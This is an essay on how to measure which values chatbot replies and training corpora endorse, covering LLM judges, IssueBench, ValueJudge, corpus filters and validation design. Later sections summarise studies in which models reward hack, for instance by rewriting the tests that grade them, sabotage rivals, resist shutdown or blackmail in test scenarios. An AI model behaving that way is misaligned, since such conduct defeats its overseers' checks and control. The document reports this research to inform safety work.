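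Labels of this kind have no negative form, so the judge records opposition to one value as support for another. For example, when users expressed deception as a value, Claude's replies tended to get labels such as "honesty" and "ethical integrity". A researcher who counted only the label "obedience" would miss every reply that argued against obedience and got the label "independence".

#### Support and resistance

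A separate prompt partly makes up for this by having the judge choose one of seven labels for how the assistant responded to the user's values.

| Response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% |

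These labels have a direction, but each covers all of a user's values at once. If a user cares about both obedience and fairness, "mild resistance" doesn't show which of the two Claude resisted.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. With the response prompt, users were found to express values in 64.3% of conversations, compared with only 45.1% with the prompt that listed users' values. One likely reason is that the response prompt covered values that the user "expresses or strongly implies", while the other covered only values that the user stated directly. The second prompt also excluded some kinds of text, so this difference in wording may not explain the whole gap.

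### Text written on request

People often ask chatbots to write or edit text. If a user asks for a wedding speech about respecting one's parents, the speech will praise that respect whatever the model's own leanings. Huang and colleagues' prompts differed in how they handled such text.

| Prompt | What it tells the judge to leave out |
|---|---|
| Values the user states | Text that the user shares for editing or review but didn't write |
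| Values the assistant states | Text that the assistant only edits, and text that is only as value-laden as the request required |
| Values the assistant expresses or demonstrates | Nothing of this kind |

The last prompt produced the paper's main results. One of the rarer labels was "filial piety", and readers can't tell from the published counts how often it came from advice and how often from speeches users had requested.

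The prompt for stated values is stricter in other ways too. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to shorten an online shop's product titles. The judge returned "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence" with the main prompt and "none" with the prompt for stated values. Under the stricter prompt, the judge also had to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism, so comparing the two sets of results wouldn't isolate the effect of excluding commissioned text.

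Huang and colleagues acknowledge that when Claude writes a prayer for a user, religious devotion guides what it writes and so fits their definition of a value. But they doubt this means Claude holds that value. They found the distinction less clear for real-world content such as marketing than for fiction.

They also found that the judge often chose "strong support" too readily when users asked for persuasive text, such as social media posts, where the task itself was to express the user's values more compellingly. They don't say how often this happened, so readers can't correct the 28.2% figure for it.

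The error could affect one of the study's main conclusions, that Claude gives disproportionately strong support to values such as community building and empowerment. Strong support was also associated with tasks that produce expressive or personal content, so some of the apparent support for community building may come from users who asked for posts about their communities. The figures for resistance are probably more reliable, because users rarely ask a chatbot to argue with them.

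#### What the validation checked

No human read the conversations in the main sample, for privacy reasons. Instead, six people reviewed the judge's output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted its list of the assistant's values in 98.8% of cases, its list of the user's values in 93.8%, and its response label in 90.0%.

Those figures are high partly because the test was easy. The reviewers thought of the values they would have listed, then checked whether the judge's list covered them and whether its reasoning made sense. Someone who can see a plausible list is more likely to accept it than to write the same one independently. The study also didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

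The prompt for stated values also scored 98.8%, even though the two prompts can produce very different answers for the same conversation, as they did for the product titles. The reviewers were evidently checking whether the judge had followed its instructions, so their approval doesn't show that either prompt measures endorsement.

One of the paper's examples shows how much room for disagreement remains. A user asks for proof that Islam forbids currency trading, then asks for a trustworthy text that says so. Both times, the assistant declines to take a position and describes the views of different scholars. The judge labelled this "neutral acknowledgement", although its instructions counted any refusal as strong resistance. Whether the assistant refused is debatable, since it answered, but not in the way the user wanted.

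### The 2026 follow-up

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, replaced the free labels with a fixed list of 339 broader values, which the researchers made by grouping the 3,307 original labels by hand. A judge then marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, divided evenly between three Claude models and 20 languages. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

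With a fixed list, every conversation gets the same 339 questions, which makes models easier to compare. But the label "absent" can still mean that Claude opposed the value, that it took no side, or that the value never came up.

The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together and summarised the patterns as four axes, such as deference versus caution and warmth versus rigor. The axes are based on marks for whether each value was present, not scores for or against it, so a model that leans towards caution isn't necessarily against deference. Claude can show warmth and rigor in the same conversation, and The Decoder reports that depth and brevity, which form another axis, could also appear together.

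The differences between models were small compared with those between conversations. Opus 4.7 scored 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.14 towards deference. If each model's scores are normally distributed with about that standard deviation, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

#### Whether the controls remove commissioned text

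Anthropic does not describe a rule that excludes text written on request. However, it adjusted the comparisons for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed, which removes part of the problem.

Suppose a judge finds respect for parents in 80% of the speeches that users request and in 5% of other replies, whichever model wrote them. If speeches make up 20% of model A's conversations and 5% of model B's, the value will appear in 20% of A's conversations and about 9% of B's. Comparing the models separately on speeches and on other replies removes this false difference.

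The adjustment can't remove differences in how models carry out the same request. If the judge finds respect for parents in 90% of model A's speeches and 70% of model B's, A may give the value more weight, or it may just follow the request more fully. This matters because the follow-up measures deference to users, among other things. A model that carries out every request thoroughly could score higher both on deference and on whatever values its users want it to promote.

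The researchers checked the judge by reviewing labels manually and by translating 800 conversations into eight languages. The translations test whether the judge treats languages alike, but not whether it can tell a view the model was asked to express from the model's own. Anthropic also says the results match how staff and users describe the models, for example that Opus 4.7 hedges more. This is some evidence that the axes track real differences in style, but weaker evidence about endorsement, because a reader would notice hedging whatever Claude's view of the subject.

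### ValueJudge and the two-stage approach

ValueJudge, Rakshit and colleagues' scorer for Schwartz's ten values, comes closer to measuring endorsement. GPT-4.1 mini first lists the values in a piece of advice, then GPT-4.1 scores each one as 1, 0 or −1.

In the first step, the prompt instructs the judge to count a value as present only if removing it would change the final recommendation. The judge should not infer values from the situation, so advice about a family doesn't automatically involve benevolence. When in doubt, the judge should leave a value out.

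These rules filter out passing mentions, but they also remove some neutral discussion before the second step can score it. In one worked example, a text leaves the decision to the user and says that it isn't especially recommending independence, and the prompt gives an empty list as the correct answer. A score of 0 therefore applies only to values that matter to the advice but that the advice doesn't clearly favour or reject.

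In the second step, the judge considers only the final recommendation. This handles reported views well, because advice can describe at length what the parents want and still recommend the opposite. It would work less well on a news report or a story, which may recommend nothing. The prompt includes several worked examples of support and neutrality, but none in which the advice goes against the value being scored. Adding some might help, since worked examples accounted for much of GPT-4's improvement on counterspeech.

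#### Agreement with people

The judge's labels had a kappa of 0.62 with the labels people had agreed on, compared with 0.81 between the two human annotators for the full set of labels. The paper gives the size of the judge's test sample as 240 texts in one place and 160 in another.

The judge therefore agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, though well above chance. The single figure of 0.62 doesn't show whether the judge mostly missed values or mostly got their direction wrong, or how well it did on any particular value, such as conformity.

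Some independent evidence suggests that the scores track something people can see. Rakshit and colleagues used ValueJudge to find places where GPT-4o's advice didn't match its stated values, then had a model rewrite the advice up to twice, which raised the match score from 0.45 to 0.58. Because the same judge guided the rewriting and scored the result, some of that gain could reflect the judge's quirks. But people who compared the original and rewritten advice without knowing which was which thought the rewritten version matched the stated values better in 65% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

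#### Merging "absent" with "neutral"

Rakshit and colleagues kept absent and neutral values separate when they tracked which values carried over from a model's reasoning to its reply. When they compared advice with stated values, they merged the two by changing every "absent" to 0.

Suppose a model says that it would encourage conformity, benevolence and security in some situation and is neutral on the other seven values. Its advice supports security and mentions nothing else. The distance between the two sets of scores is

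*D* = (|*v*₁ − *a*₁| + … + |*v*₁₀ − *a*₁₀|) / 20

where *v* is the stated score for each value and *a* is the score in the advice. Conformity and benevolence each contribute 1, so *D* = 2/20 = 0.10. The result would be the same if the advice had discussed both values at length without taking a side. Meanwhile, the seven values on which the model was neutral count as perfect matches, even though the advice never touched on them.

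The poor match between models' stated values and their advice, with scores of 0.44 to 0.48, may partly reflect how much the advice left out rather than how often it contradicted those values. A short reply can't promote every value that a model would encourage in principle, and ValueJudge's instructions favour missing a value over including a doubtful one. Both kinds of omission count as mismatches.

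Merging may also partly explain why GPT-4o's match scores for benevolence and self-direction were close to those for random labels, even though its stated views often favoured encouraging both values. Its scores were better for tradition, on which its stated views were more often neutral. Advice that is silent on a value counts as a match when the stated view is neutral and as a mismatch when it is favourable, so some of this pattern could arise even if the advice never contradicted the stated views.

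### Does compliance show endorsement?

Even if a judge labels every text correctly, the labels don't show whether a model holds the values endorsed in text that a user requested. If a user asks for a speech in favour of obedience and the model writes one, the speech endorses obedience, but the model may not.

There are two reasons to count the values expressed in a speech that a model writes on request. Models refuse some requests, so agreeing to one is a choice, and Huang and colleagues think that it implies some level of acceptance. The speech may also persuade its audience whether or not the model holds those values, so a study of which values a chatbot's output spreads should include it.

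A speech that a model writes for a user should not count as the model's endorsement, mainly because the same model will often write the opposite speech for the next user. We don't conclude that a speechwriter who works for both parties supports both. When a model is willing to write something, it tolerates the content, which is much weaker than endorsing it.

Whether commissioned text should count depends on what is being measured. It belongs in a measure of what users read. In a measure of the model's own lean, it should count only where the model did something that the request left open, such as adding an argument, softening a claim or refusing. To identify those parts, a judge needs to see the request as well as the finished text.

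### Asking for both sides

Varying the request is another way to separate its effect from the model's lean. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots and replaced the subject of each with a blank. They filled the blanks with 212 political issues, each in neutral, positive and negative form, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This gave about 2.49 million prompts, of which they used 636,000 to test eight models in November 2024.

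The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave each answer one of six labels: only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral or ambivalent, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal. On 500 answers that people had labelled, its average F1 was 0.77. The score rose to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same label, and the judge almost never confused positive with negative.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. An issue appears in a column if at least half of the model's answers on that issue got the same label, out of six possible labels. The supportive and critical columns each combine the "only" and "mostly" labels.

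| Request | Supportive | Neutral | Critical | Refused | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67 | 69 | 44 | 0 | 32 |
| Positive | 167 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 33 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 15 |

The model was consistently supportive on 167 of the 212 issues when the request was positive and consistently critical on 197 when it was negative, so it must have been both on at least 152 issues (167 + 197 − 212). On those issues, a judge that saw only one set of answers would reach the opposite conclusion from a judge that saw only the other. When the request was neutral, the model consistently supported only 67 issues, so on at least 100 of the 167 its consistent support appeared only when users asked for it.

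GPT-4o mini usually wrote what users wanted, but less fully when the request went against its default, so its compliance still gave some information about its lean. The more often it was entirely positive about an issue in response to neutral requests, the less often it was entirely negative when asked to be, with a correlation of −0.65 across issues.

A single hedge is harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini consistently added some drawbacks on 77 issues when asked to praise them, and some benefits on 86 when asked to criticise them. Much of this could be a general habit of giving both sides. A hedge is better evidence of a lean if the model hedges only when praising an issue or only when criticising it.

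Llama 3.1 8B also consistently refused positive requests on 24 issues but negative requests on only four. It was probably mostly refusing to praise things that few people would defend, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. This still supports the view that willingness to write something is at least somewhat informative.

#### Applying the design to obedience

The same design would work for a value. In this made-up example, three models each write many speeches in response to three requests.

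| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about children obeying their parents | Balanced | Supportive | Supportive |
| A speech about why this is good | Supportive | Supportive | Supportive |
| A speech about why this is bad | Critical | Critical | Critical, but with a defence of obedience |

A researcher who had only the speeches on why obedience is good could not tell the three models apart. The neutral request shows that B and C lean towards obedience, and the critical request shows that C's lean is harder to override.

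Even a neutral request can favour one side through its wording, though, as "helping the homeless" and "domestic violence" do, both of which are neutral forms in the dataset. The type of text matters too, because some requests are for stories and scripts, in which a character's view may differ from the author's. Using many varied requests, as Röttger and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one of them.

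Röttger and colleagues' results concern stances on issues, and the same stance can rest on different values. All the models they tested strongly favoured legalising same-sex marriage in response to neutral requests. They suggest that this could come from training models to encourage fairness and kindness, but say their data can't settle the cause. A study of obedience would have to ask about obedience directly, or have the judge record the reasons each text gives.

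### How judges compare with lexicons and embeddings

Language models are better than lexicons and embeddings at telling support from opposition, and they can follow a rule about whose view to score. In the studies of election tweets and of debates with GPT-4o, they tracked people's stances better than a sentiment lexicon or embedding axes did.

Language models are less reliable at recognising that a text takes no side, and some of the judges in the negation study hardly ever gave that answer. Lexicon scores are also easier to reproduce and trace.

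None of these studies isolated the effect of telling a judge to exclude text that users requested. Huang and colleagues used prompts with and without that instruction, but the prompts differed in other ways, and the validation didn't compare them on requested text. The instruction might remove most of the false endorsements, but it might also make the judge ignore values that the model added unprompted.

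It is also unclear how much judges favour models like themselves. Claude models labelled Claude's conversations in both Anthropic studies, and Llama 3.1 70B was both the judge and one of the models tested in IssueBench. Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude's training, which emphasises helpfulness, may make it too quick to see helpfulness in a reply, but may also make it better at recognising the principles behind Claude's answers. Having a model from another developer label a sample of the same conversations would show how often the two judges disagree, though people would still have to decide which was right.

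## Scoring the values in training corpora

A developer may want to know how much of a training corpus promotes obedience, either to compare it with another corpus or to delete that material before training. The methods in the previous sections work on documents as well as on chatbot answers, and the procedure usually has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample, since a pre-training corpus is too large to score in full.
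2. Score each document with a lexicon, an embedding, a classifier or a judge.
3. Combine the scores into one number for the corpus, such as the share of documents above a cutoff.
4. Compare that number with the same number for other corpora, or delete every document above the cutoff.

If a scorer tends to make the same mistake, its errors on single documents won't average out over millions of them.

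### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose a scorer is meant to find documents that endorse obedience. It flags 90% of documents that endorse it, 60% of those that only discuss or criticise it, and 1% of irrelevant ones. Corpora A and B contain the same share of endorsing documents.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that endorse obedience | 5% | 5% |
| Documents that only discuss it | 15% | 3% |
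| Irrelevant documents | 80% | 92% |
| Flagged because they endorse it | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Flagged although they only discuss it | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| Flagged although irrelevant | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| **Total flagged** | **14.3%** | **7.2%** |

Corpus A appears to promote obedience twice as much as corpus B, and the whole difference comes from discussion.

With a random sample of 1,000 documents from A, the flagged share will usually fall within about 2.2 percentage points of 14.3%, and with a million documents, within 0.07 points. The larger sample makes the false difference between A and B look more certain without bringing the estimate any closer to 5%.

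If *e* is the share of documents that endorse obedience and *d* the share that only discuss it, the scorer flags

0.90*e* + 0.60*d* + 0.01(1 − *e* − *d*) = 0.01 + 0.89*e* + 0.59*d*

An extra percentage point of discussion therefore raises the score about two-thirds as much as an extra percentage point of endorsement. A corpus with 10% endorsement and 3% discussion would score 11.7%, lower than corpus A, despite having twice as much endorsement. The bias would cancel out of a comparison if every corpus had the same amount of discussion, but a corpus full of news and forum debates probably has more discussion than a corpus full of manuals.

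The same scorer is misleading when used as a filter. Deleting every document it flags in A removes nine-tenths of those that endorse obedience, so the filter looks successful to anyone who inspects only the remaining documents. But 63% of the deleted documents merely discussed obedience, and only 31% endorsed it.

Counts can be wrong even when the researcher only wants to know whether a text mentions a value. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared a classifier's counts with expert labels on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The classifier found 39% too few mentions of values with the default cutoff and 28% too many with the cutoff that gave the best F1 score.

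Differences between groups of texts also tend to shrink. In an example from Yeste and Rosso, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A classifier that finds half of these sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences, reducing the difference from 8 points to 3.6. Real differences can even change sign. The experts found stimulation in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, while the language model Gemma-2-9B found it more often in the news sentences.

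A researcher can correct such counts with a sample of labelled documents, but the corrected counts can only reflect what was labelled. The labels in this study again merge attained and constrained values, so even perfectly corrected counts would not show which values the texts endorse.

### One value label per conversation

Developers often train chatbots on preference data, in which each prompt has a "chosen" reply and a "rejected" one. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference dataset and two other datasets that pair questions or instructions with answers. Five annotators gave each of 6,501 conversations from hh-rlhf one of seven value labels. A classifier trained on those labels then scored all three datasets.

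The labels don't record stance, and some seem to follow the subject of the conversation. In one example labelled as justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant asks whether the user is sure. In another, which the annotators labelled as civility and tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women and the assistant suggests redefining the word "woman". Obi and colleagues point out that this reply is antisocial and cite it as a reason to audit such data, but they count it in the same total as replies that defend tolerance.

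The classifier gave the chosen and rejected halves of hh-rlhf almost identical profiles:

| Value | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

This could mean that the people who compared the replies didn't favour any of these values. It could also reflect the classifier's limits. The two halves of a pair share the whole conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the part that differed. A classifier that mostly detects the topic would also produce the same table, whatever stances the replies took.

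People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and accepted 84% of them. This supports the study's main conclusion, that these datasets contain few conversations about justice or rights. Because that conclusion is about which topics the conversations cover, the labels only need to identify what a conversation is about, not what it endorses.

### Studies that score stance separately

*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* scores Reddit posts for their relevance to a value and then for their stance toward it. The study averages relevance over all of a community's sampled posts, but stance only over the posts that passed the relevance test. By relevance alone, r/atheism ranks near the top for tradition, alongside r/religion and r/AskAPriest, and r/policebrutality ranks among the highest for conformity.

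Keeping the averages separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the stance model was trained only on texts that were for or against a value. The researchers also excluded neutral and irrelevant posts when they measured its F1 score of 0.72, so we don't know how it classifies neutral posts. If it tends to classify questions about tradition as support, a community that asks many such questions will appear to favour tradition.

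#### Political stances in pre-training and post-training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied six datasets used to train three families of open models. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset. Two language models, with one acting as tie-breaker, classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as expanding social welfare or restricting migration.

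For each policy, the corpus score was (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* and *O* are the numbers of documents supporting and opposing it. This is the same ratio as for a party's position in its election programme. Neutral documents don't affect the score if the judge recognises them as neutral. A corpus with 30 documents on each side scores 0, but if the judge also mistakes 20 neutral documents for support, the score rises to (50 − 30)/80, or 0.25.

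The judge had an average F1 of 0.81 on 200 documents labelled by people. Its precision was lowest, at 69%, for law and order, which was also the policy with the weakest stance in the data. Judging errors could account for some of that weakness.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios ranging from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. The two post-training datasets had a smaller share of political material than the pre-training ones, but it leaned further left.

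The models' own stances followed a similar pattern across the eight policies, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's scores and those of its training data. Ceron and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish causation. The four pre-training corpora also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably resemble a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as closely as its own.

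#### Value Drifts

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracks models' stances through post-training, when developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. The researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

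To score the training data, they used embeddings to find items similar to the test questions, then had the judge label each item's stance. The encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, did badly on Blair and colleagues' hard triplets, but here they needed it only to match topics.

| Dataset | What it contains | Most common stance | Effect on Llama 3 3B's answers about immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real conversations with chatbots | Neutral, 72.3% | Neutral probability rose by 0.38 |
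| Alpaca | Synthetic instructions and answers | Support, 67% | Support probability rose by 0.15 |

The change with WildChat came early, within about the first 9% of training steps.

Later training on preference data changed the stances little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected replies in two standard datasets, one of them hh-rlhf, differed only slightly in stance in most cases. This is better evidence than the matching profiles in *Value Imprint*, because the judge Bhatia and colleagues used could detect differences in stance.

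A later experiment used 9,453 artificial pairs of replies, with one reply supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive replies were marked as preferred, training with a method called DPO raised Llama 3 3B's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. Training on the same pairs with another method, PPO, had almost no effect. Even an accurate corpus score therefore can't predict on its own how much training will change a model's stance.

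### Training on documents that only describe a behaviour

A document can also teach a behaviour without endorsing it. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that violates the request's intent, for example by rewriting the tests that grade a program.

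Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents about a fictional world. In the "anti" set, Claude follows the user's intent and never reward hacks, while in the "pro" set it reward hacks whenever it can. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and they use related words about equally often. The researchers continued training pre-trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that created an incentive to cheat.

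| Model | Reward hacking before | After "anti" documents | After "pro" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

A word count would give the two sets similar scores even though they changed behaviour in opposite directions. An endorsement score might not separate them either, because a careful judge could mark the claim that Claude always reward hacks as a neutral description. The sets differed most clearly in how they led the model to predict Claude would behave.

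The "anti" documents argued against reward hacking and reduced it in the XL model, but they also raised the share of answers whose reasoning was about maximising reward, from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute this increase to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward.

In one of the models tested, the "pro" documents did not increase reward hacking, and in another the "anti" documents did not reduce it. The experiment also used an unnaturally large amount of this text, 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other, all at the end of pre-training. More realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, though some smaller effects remained.

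### Pre-training on text about misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. One model used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems. The AI systems chose misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers, in one model's documents and aligned actions in the other's.

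The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Training data | Questions covered by synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
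| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The filter was a two-stage blocklist that targeted general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data. By design, it could remove a film review that condemns HAL, even though such a review doesn't endorse HAL's killings. Because the filter removed many kinds of AI discussion at once, the lower rates don't show whether warnings, fiction or neutral reports had caused the problem.

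Adding aligned examples worked much better than filtering. Many of these examples describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then rejects it, so a filter for mentions of misalignment could delete some of the most useful material. The advantage lasted through post-training. With a prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

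The misaligned examples had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model that had seen them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. Their models were small, and they trained only one of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The models were also tested by choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

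### Disclaimers, reasons and demonstrations

A model may learn a claim from a document that does not endorse it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training on documents containing invented facts could increase a model's belief in those facts even when the documents were clearly marked as false. The markers weakened the effect but did not always prevent it, although the models could recognise the disclaimers when asked about them. Critical framing may therefore protect human readers better than it protects models in training.

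Other evidence suggests that endorsement does add something. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes an attempt to stop models from sabotaging rivals or protecting themselves from shutdown in test scenarios. Training on responses that only avoided the bad action reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. When the researchers kept the desired behaviour the same but rewrote the responses to include reasoning about the values and ethics behind it, the rate fell to 3%.

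Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced its blackmail rate in a test from 65% to 19%, even though the documents were unrelated to the test scenario.

A few examples can still outweigh large amounts of approving text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI systems that follow the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

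Replacing 164 of the example decisions with ones that favoured profit cut that figure to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Someone auditing the 190 million tokens would have correctly found strong support for the charter but wrongly predicted what the model would do.

Descriptions also had less effect than demonstrations. The example decisions never involved two of the charter's clauses. The charter documents raised the model's compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53%, but the gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations of the clauses with descriptions of AI systems following them.

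### Choosing what a filter removes

These experiments give developers a reason to filter out some text that doesn't endorse the behaviour they want to prevent. Tice and colleagues reported that their blocklist did this. A developer who uses a similar filter should describe it as removing documents that discuss a behaviour, rather than documents that promote it, so that other researchers know it may also have removed criticism, news and history.

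The case for removing discussion is weaker for values such as obedience. Hu, Tice and their colleagues studied text about AI systems, which a model may treat as information about itself. An essay on whether children should obey their parents isn't about the model, and none of these experiments tested what a model learns from such essays.

Removing every objectionable document does not guarantee a good result either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can learn unsafe or discriminatory responses from examples that were appropriate in their original context, so checking examples one at a time may not be enough.

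Another option is to predict what a model would learn from the data and filter on that prediction. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tried this on 1,000 chat examples that had already passed content moderation. On a multiple-choice test, filtering by forecast led to the smallest increase in misalignment in all four models, tying with an ordinary classifier in one of them. Deleting half the data at random was the worst option in three of the four, so training on less data alone doesn't explain the benefit. On a separate test with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the forecast filter and 0.13 with no filter, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

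## Validation tests that reveal the confound

Suppose 1,000 texts mention obedience: 900 support it, 60 take no side and 40 oppose it. A program that labels every text "supports" will be right 90% of the time, and so will a word count that treats every mention as approval. Neither can detect opposition, but both would look good in a paper that reported only accuracy.

Recall, the share of each kind of text that a program labels correctly, shows the problem. This program's recall is 100% for support and 0% for neutrality and opposition. The average is one third, which is no better than guessing. A program that labeled 80% of each kind correctly would be far more useful, but anyone choosing by accuracy would reject it.

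Average recall doesn't show why a program fails. It might miss opposition because it ignores "not", or because it treats quotations as the author's own words. Telling these causes apart requires texts in which topic, stance and wording vary independently.

### A crossed test set

A researcher can build such a set in six steps:

1. Define the value in one sentence, and choose an unrelated topic, such as recycling, for comparison.
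2. For each topic, write texts that support it, oppose it and take no side.
3. Write each kind of text in four forms: plain, with a negation, with a quotation, and without any of the usual value words.
4. Include minimal pairs that reverse the stance, and paraphrases that keep it but change the words. (The hard triplets that exposed the encoders combined the two.)
5. Ask several people who haven't seen the intended labels to record the author's stance and, separately, whose view the text states.
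6. Run the scorer and report its errors for each combination of topic, stance and form.

The table shows the half of the set that refers to obedience.

| Form | Support | No side | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Children should obey their parents | Surveys ask whether children obey their parents | Obeying parents is bad for children |
| Negated | Children should never disobey their parents | The survey did not ask whether children obey | Children should not have to obey their parents |
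| Quoted | "Obey your parents" is advice every child needs | The head teacher wrote "Obey your parents" on the board | "Obey your parents" is terrible advice |
| No value words | When a mother decides, that settles it | In some homes the parents decide, and in others everyone votes | Children should overrule their mothers whenever they like |

The matching texts about recycling bring the set to 24 cells. A signed score for obedience should be zero in all 12 recycling cells, however strongly the author feels about recycling. Labelling the speaker separately helps with sentences like the one about the head teacher. A positive score there would suggest that the scorer attributed the teacher's view to the author.

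The recycling texts are needed even though the confusion concerns texts about obedience. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) show why in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*. They used encoders to find arguments that supported or attacked a claim, and recorded whether each result had the wrong stance or the wrong topic. Before further training, 39.7% of the results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Training on arguments that differed only in stance cut this to 2%.

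On another set of arguments, however, the same training raised the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%, and from 7.5% to 22.6% for a second encoder, Instructor-XL. The encoders had begun to rely more on words such as "supporting" and less on the topic. A value scorer repaired in the same way might start to count enthusiasm for recycling as support for obedience, and only the recycling texts would reveal the error.

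### Separating topic from stance with a regression

Many scorers return a number instead of a label. A regression can then estimate how much of the number comes from topic and how much from stance:

score = *b*₀ + *b*ₜ × *T* + *b*ₛ × *S*

*T* is 1 if the text refers to obedience and 0 otherwise. *S* is +1 if the text supports obedience, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 for everything else, including all the recycling texts. An ideal signed score has a *b*ₜ of zero and a positive *b*ₛ, while a pure presence score has a positive *b*ₜ and a *b*ₛ of zero.

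Suppose a scorer produces these averages, with equal numbers of texts in the last three rows.

| Texts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Do not refer to obedience | 0.05 |
| Oppose it | 0.55 |
| Take no side | 0.60 |
| Support it | 0.80 |

The topic coefficient *b*ₜ is the average of the last three rows minus the first row, or 0.60. The stance coefficient *b*ₛ is half the gap between support and opposition, or 0.125. The topic coefficient is almost five times as large as the stance one.

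This scorer gives supporting texts higher scores than opposing ones, but it would still rank the two models from the first section in the wrong order, giving model A an average of 0.43 and model B 0.30.

Model A mentions obedience in 25 percentage points more of its answers than model B does, and B leads by 20 points on support minus opposition. The scorer ranks B above A only if 0.20 × *b*ₛ is greater than 0.25 × *b*ₜ, so *b*ₛ must be more than 1.25 times *b*ₜ. In this example, *b*ₛ is about a fifth of *b*ₜ.

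A single stance coefficient can hide a difference in how strongly a scorer responds to support and opposition. Here, support adds 0.20 to the neutral score but opposition subtracts only 0.05, so the two effects are worth estimating separately. *From traces to measures* (2024) found a similar imbalance when language models rated the strength of attitudes in a text. The ratings were reliable and went up with expressions of support, but they lacked the expected link with expressions of opposition. The prompts may have measured how positive people were instead of how strongly they felt, although the paper also raises the possibility that opposition was a poor test of strength.

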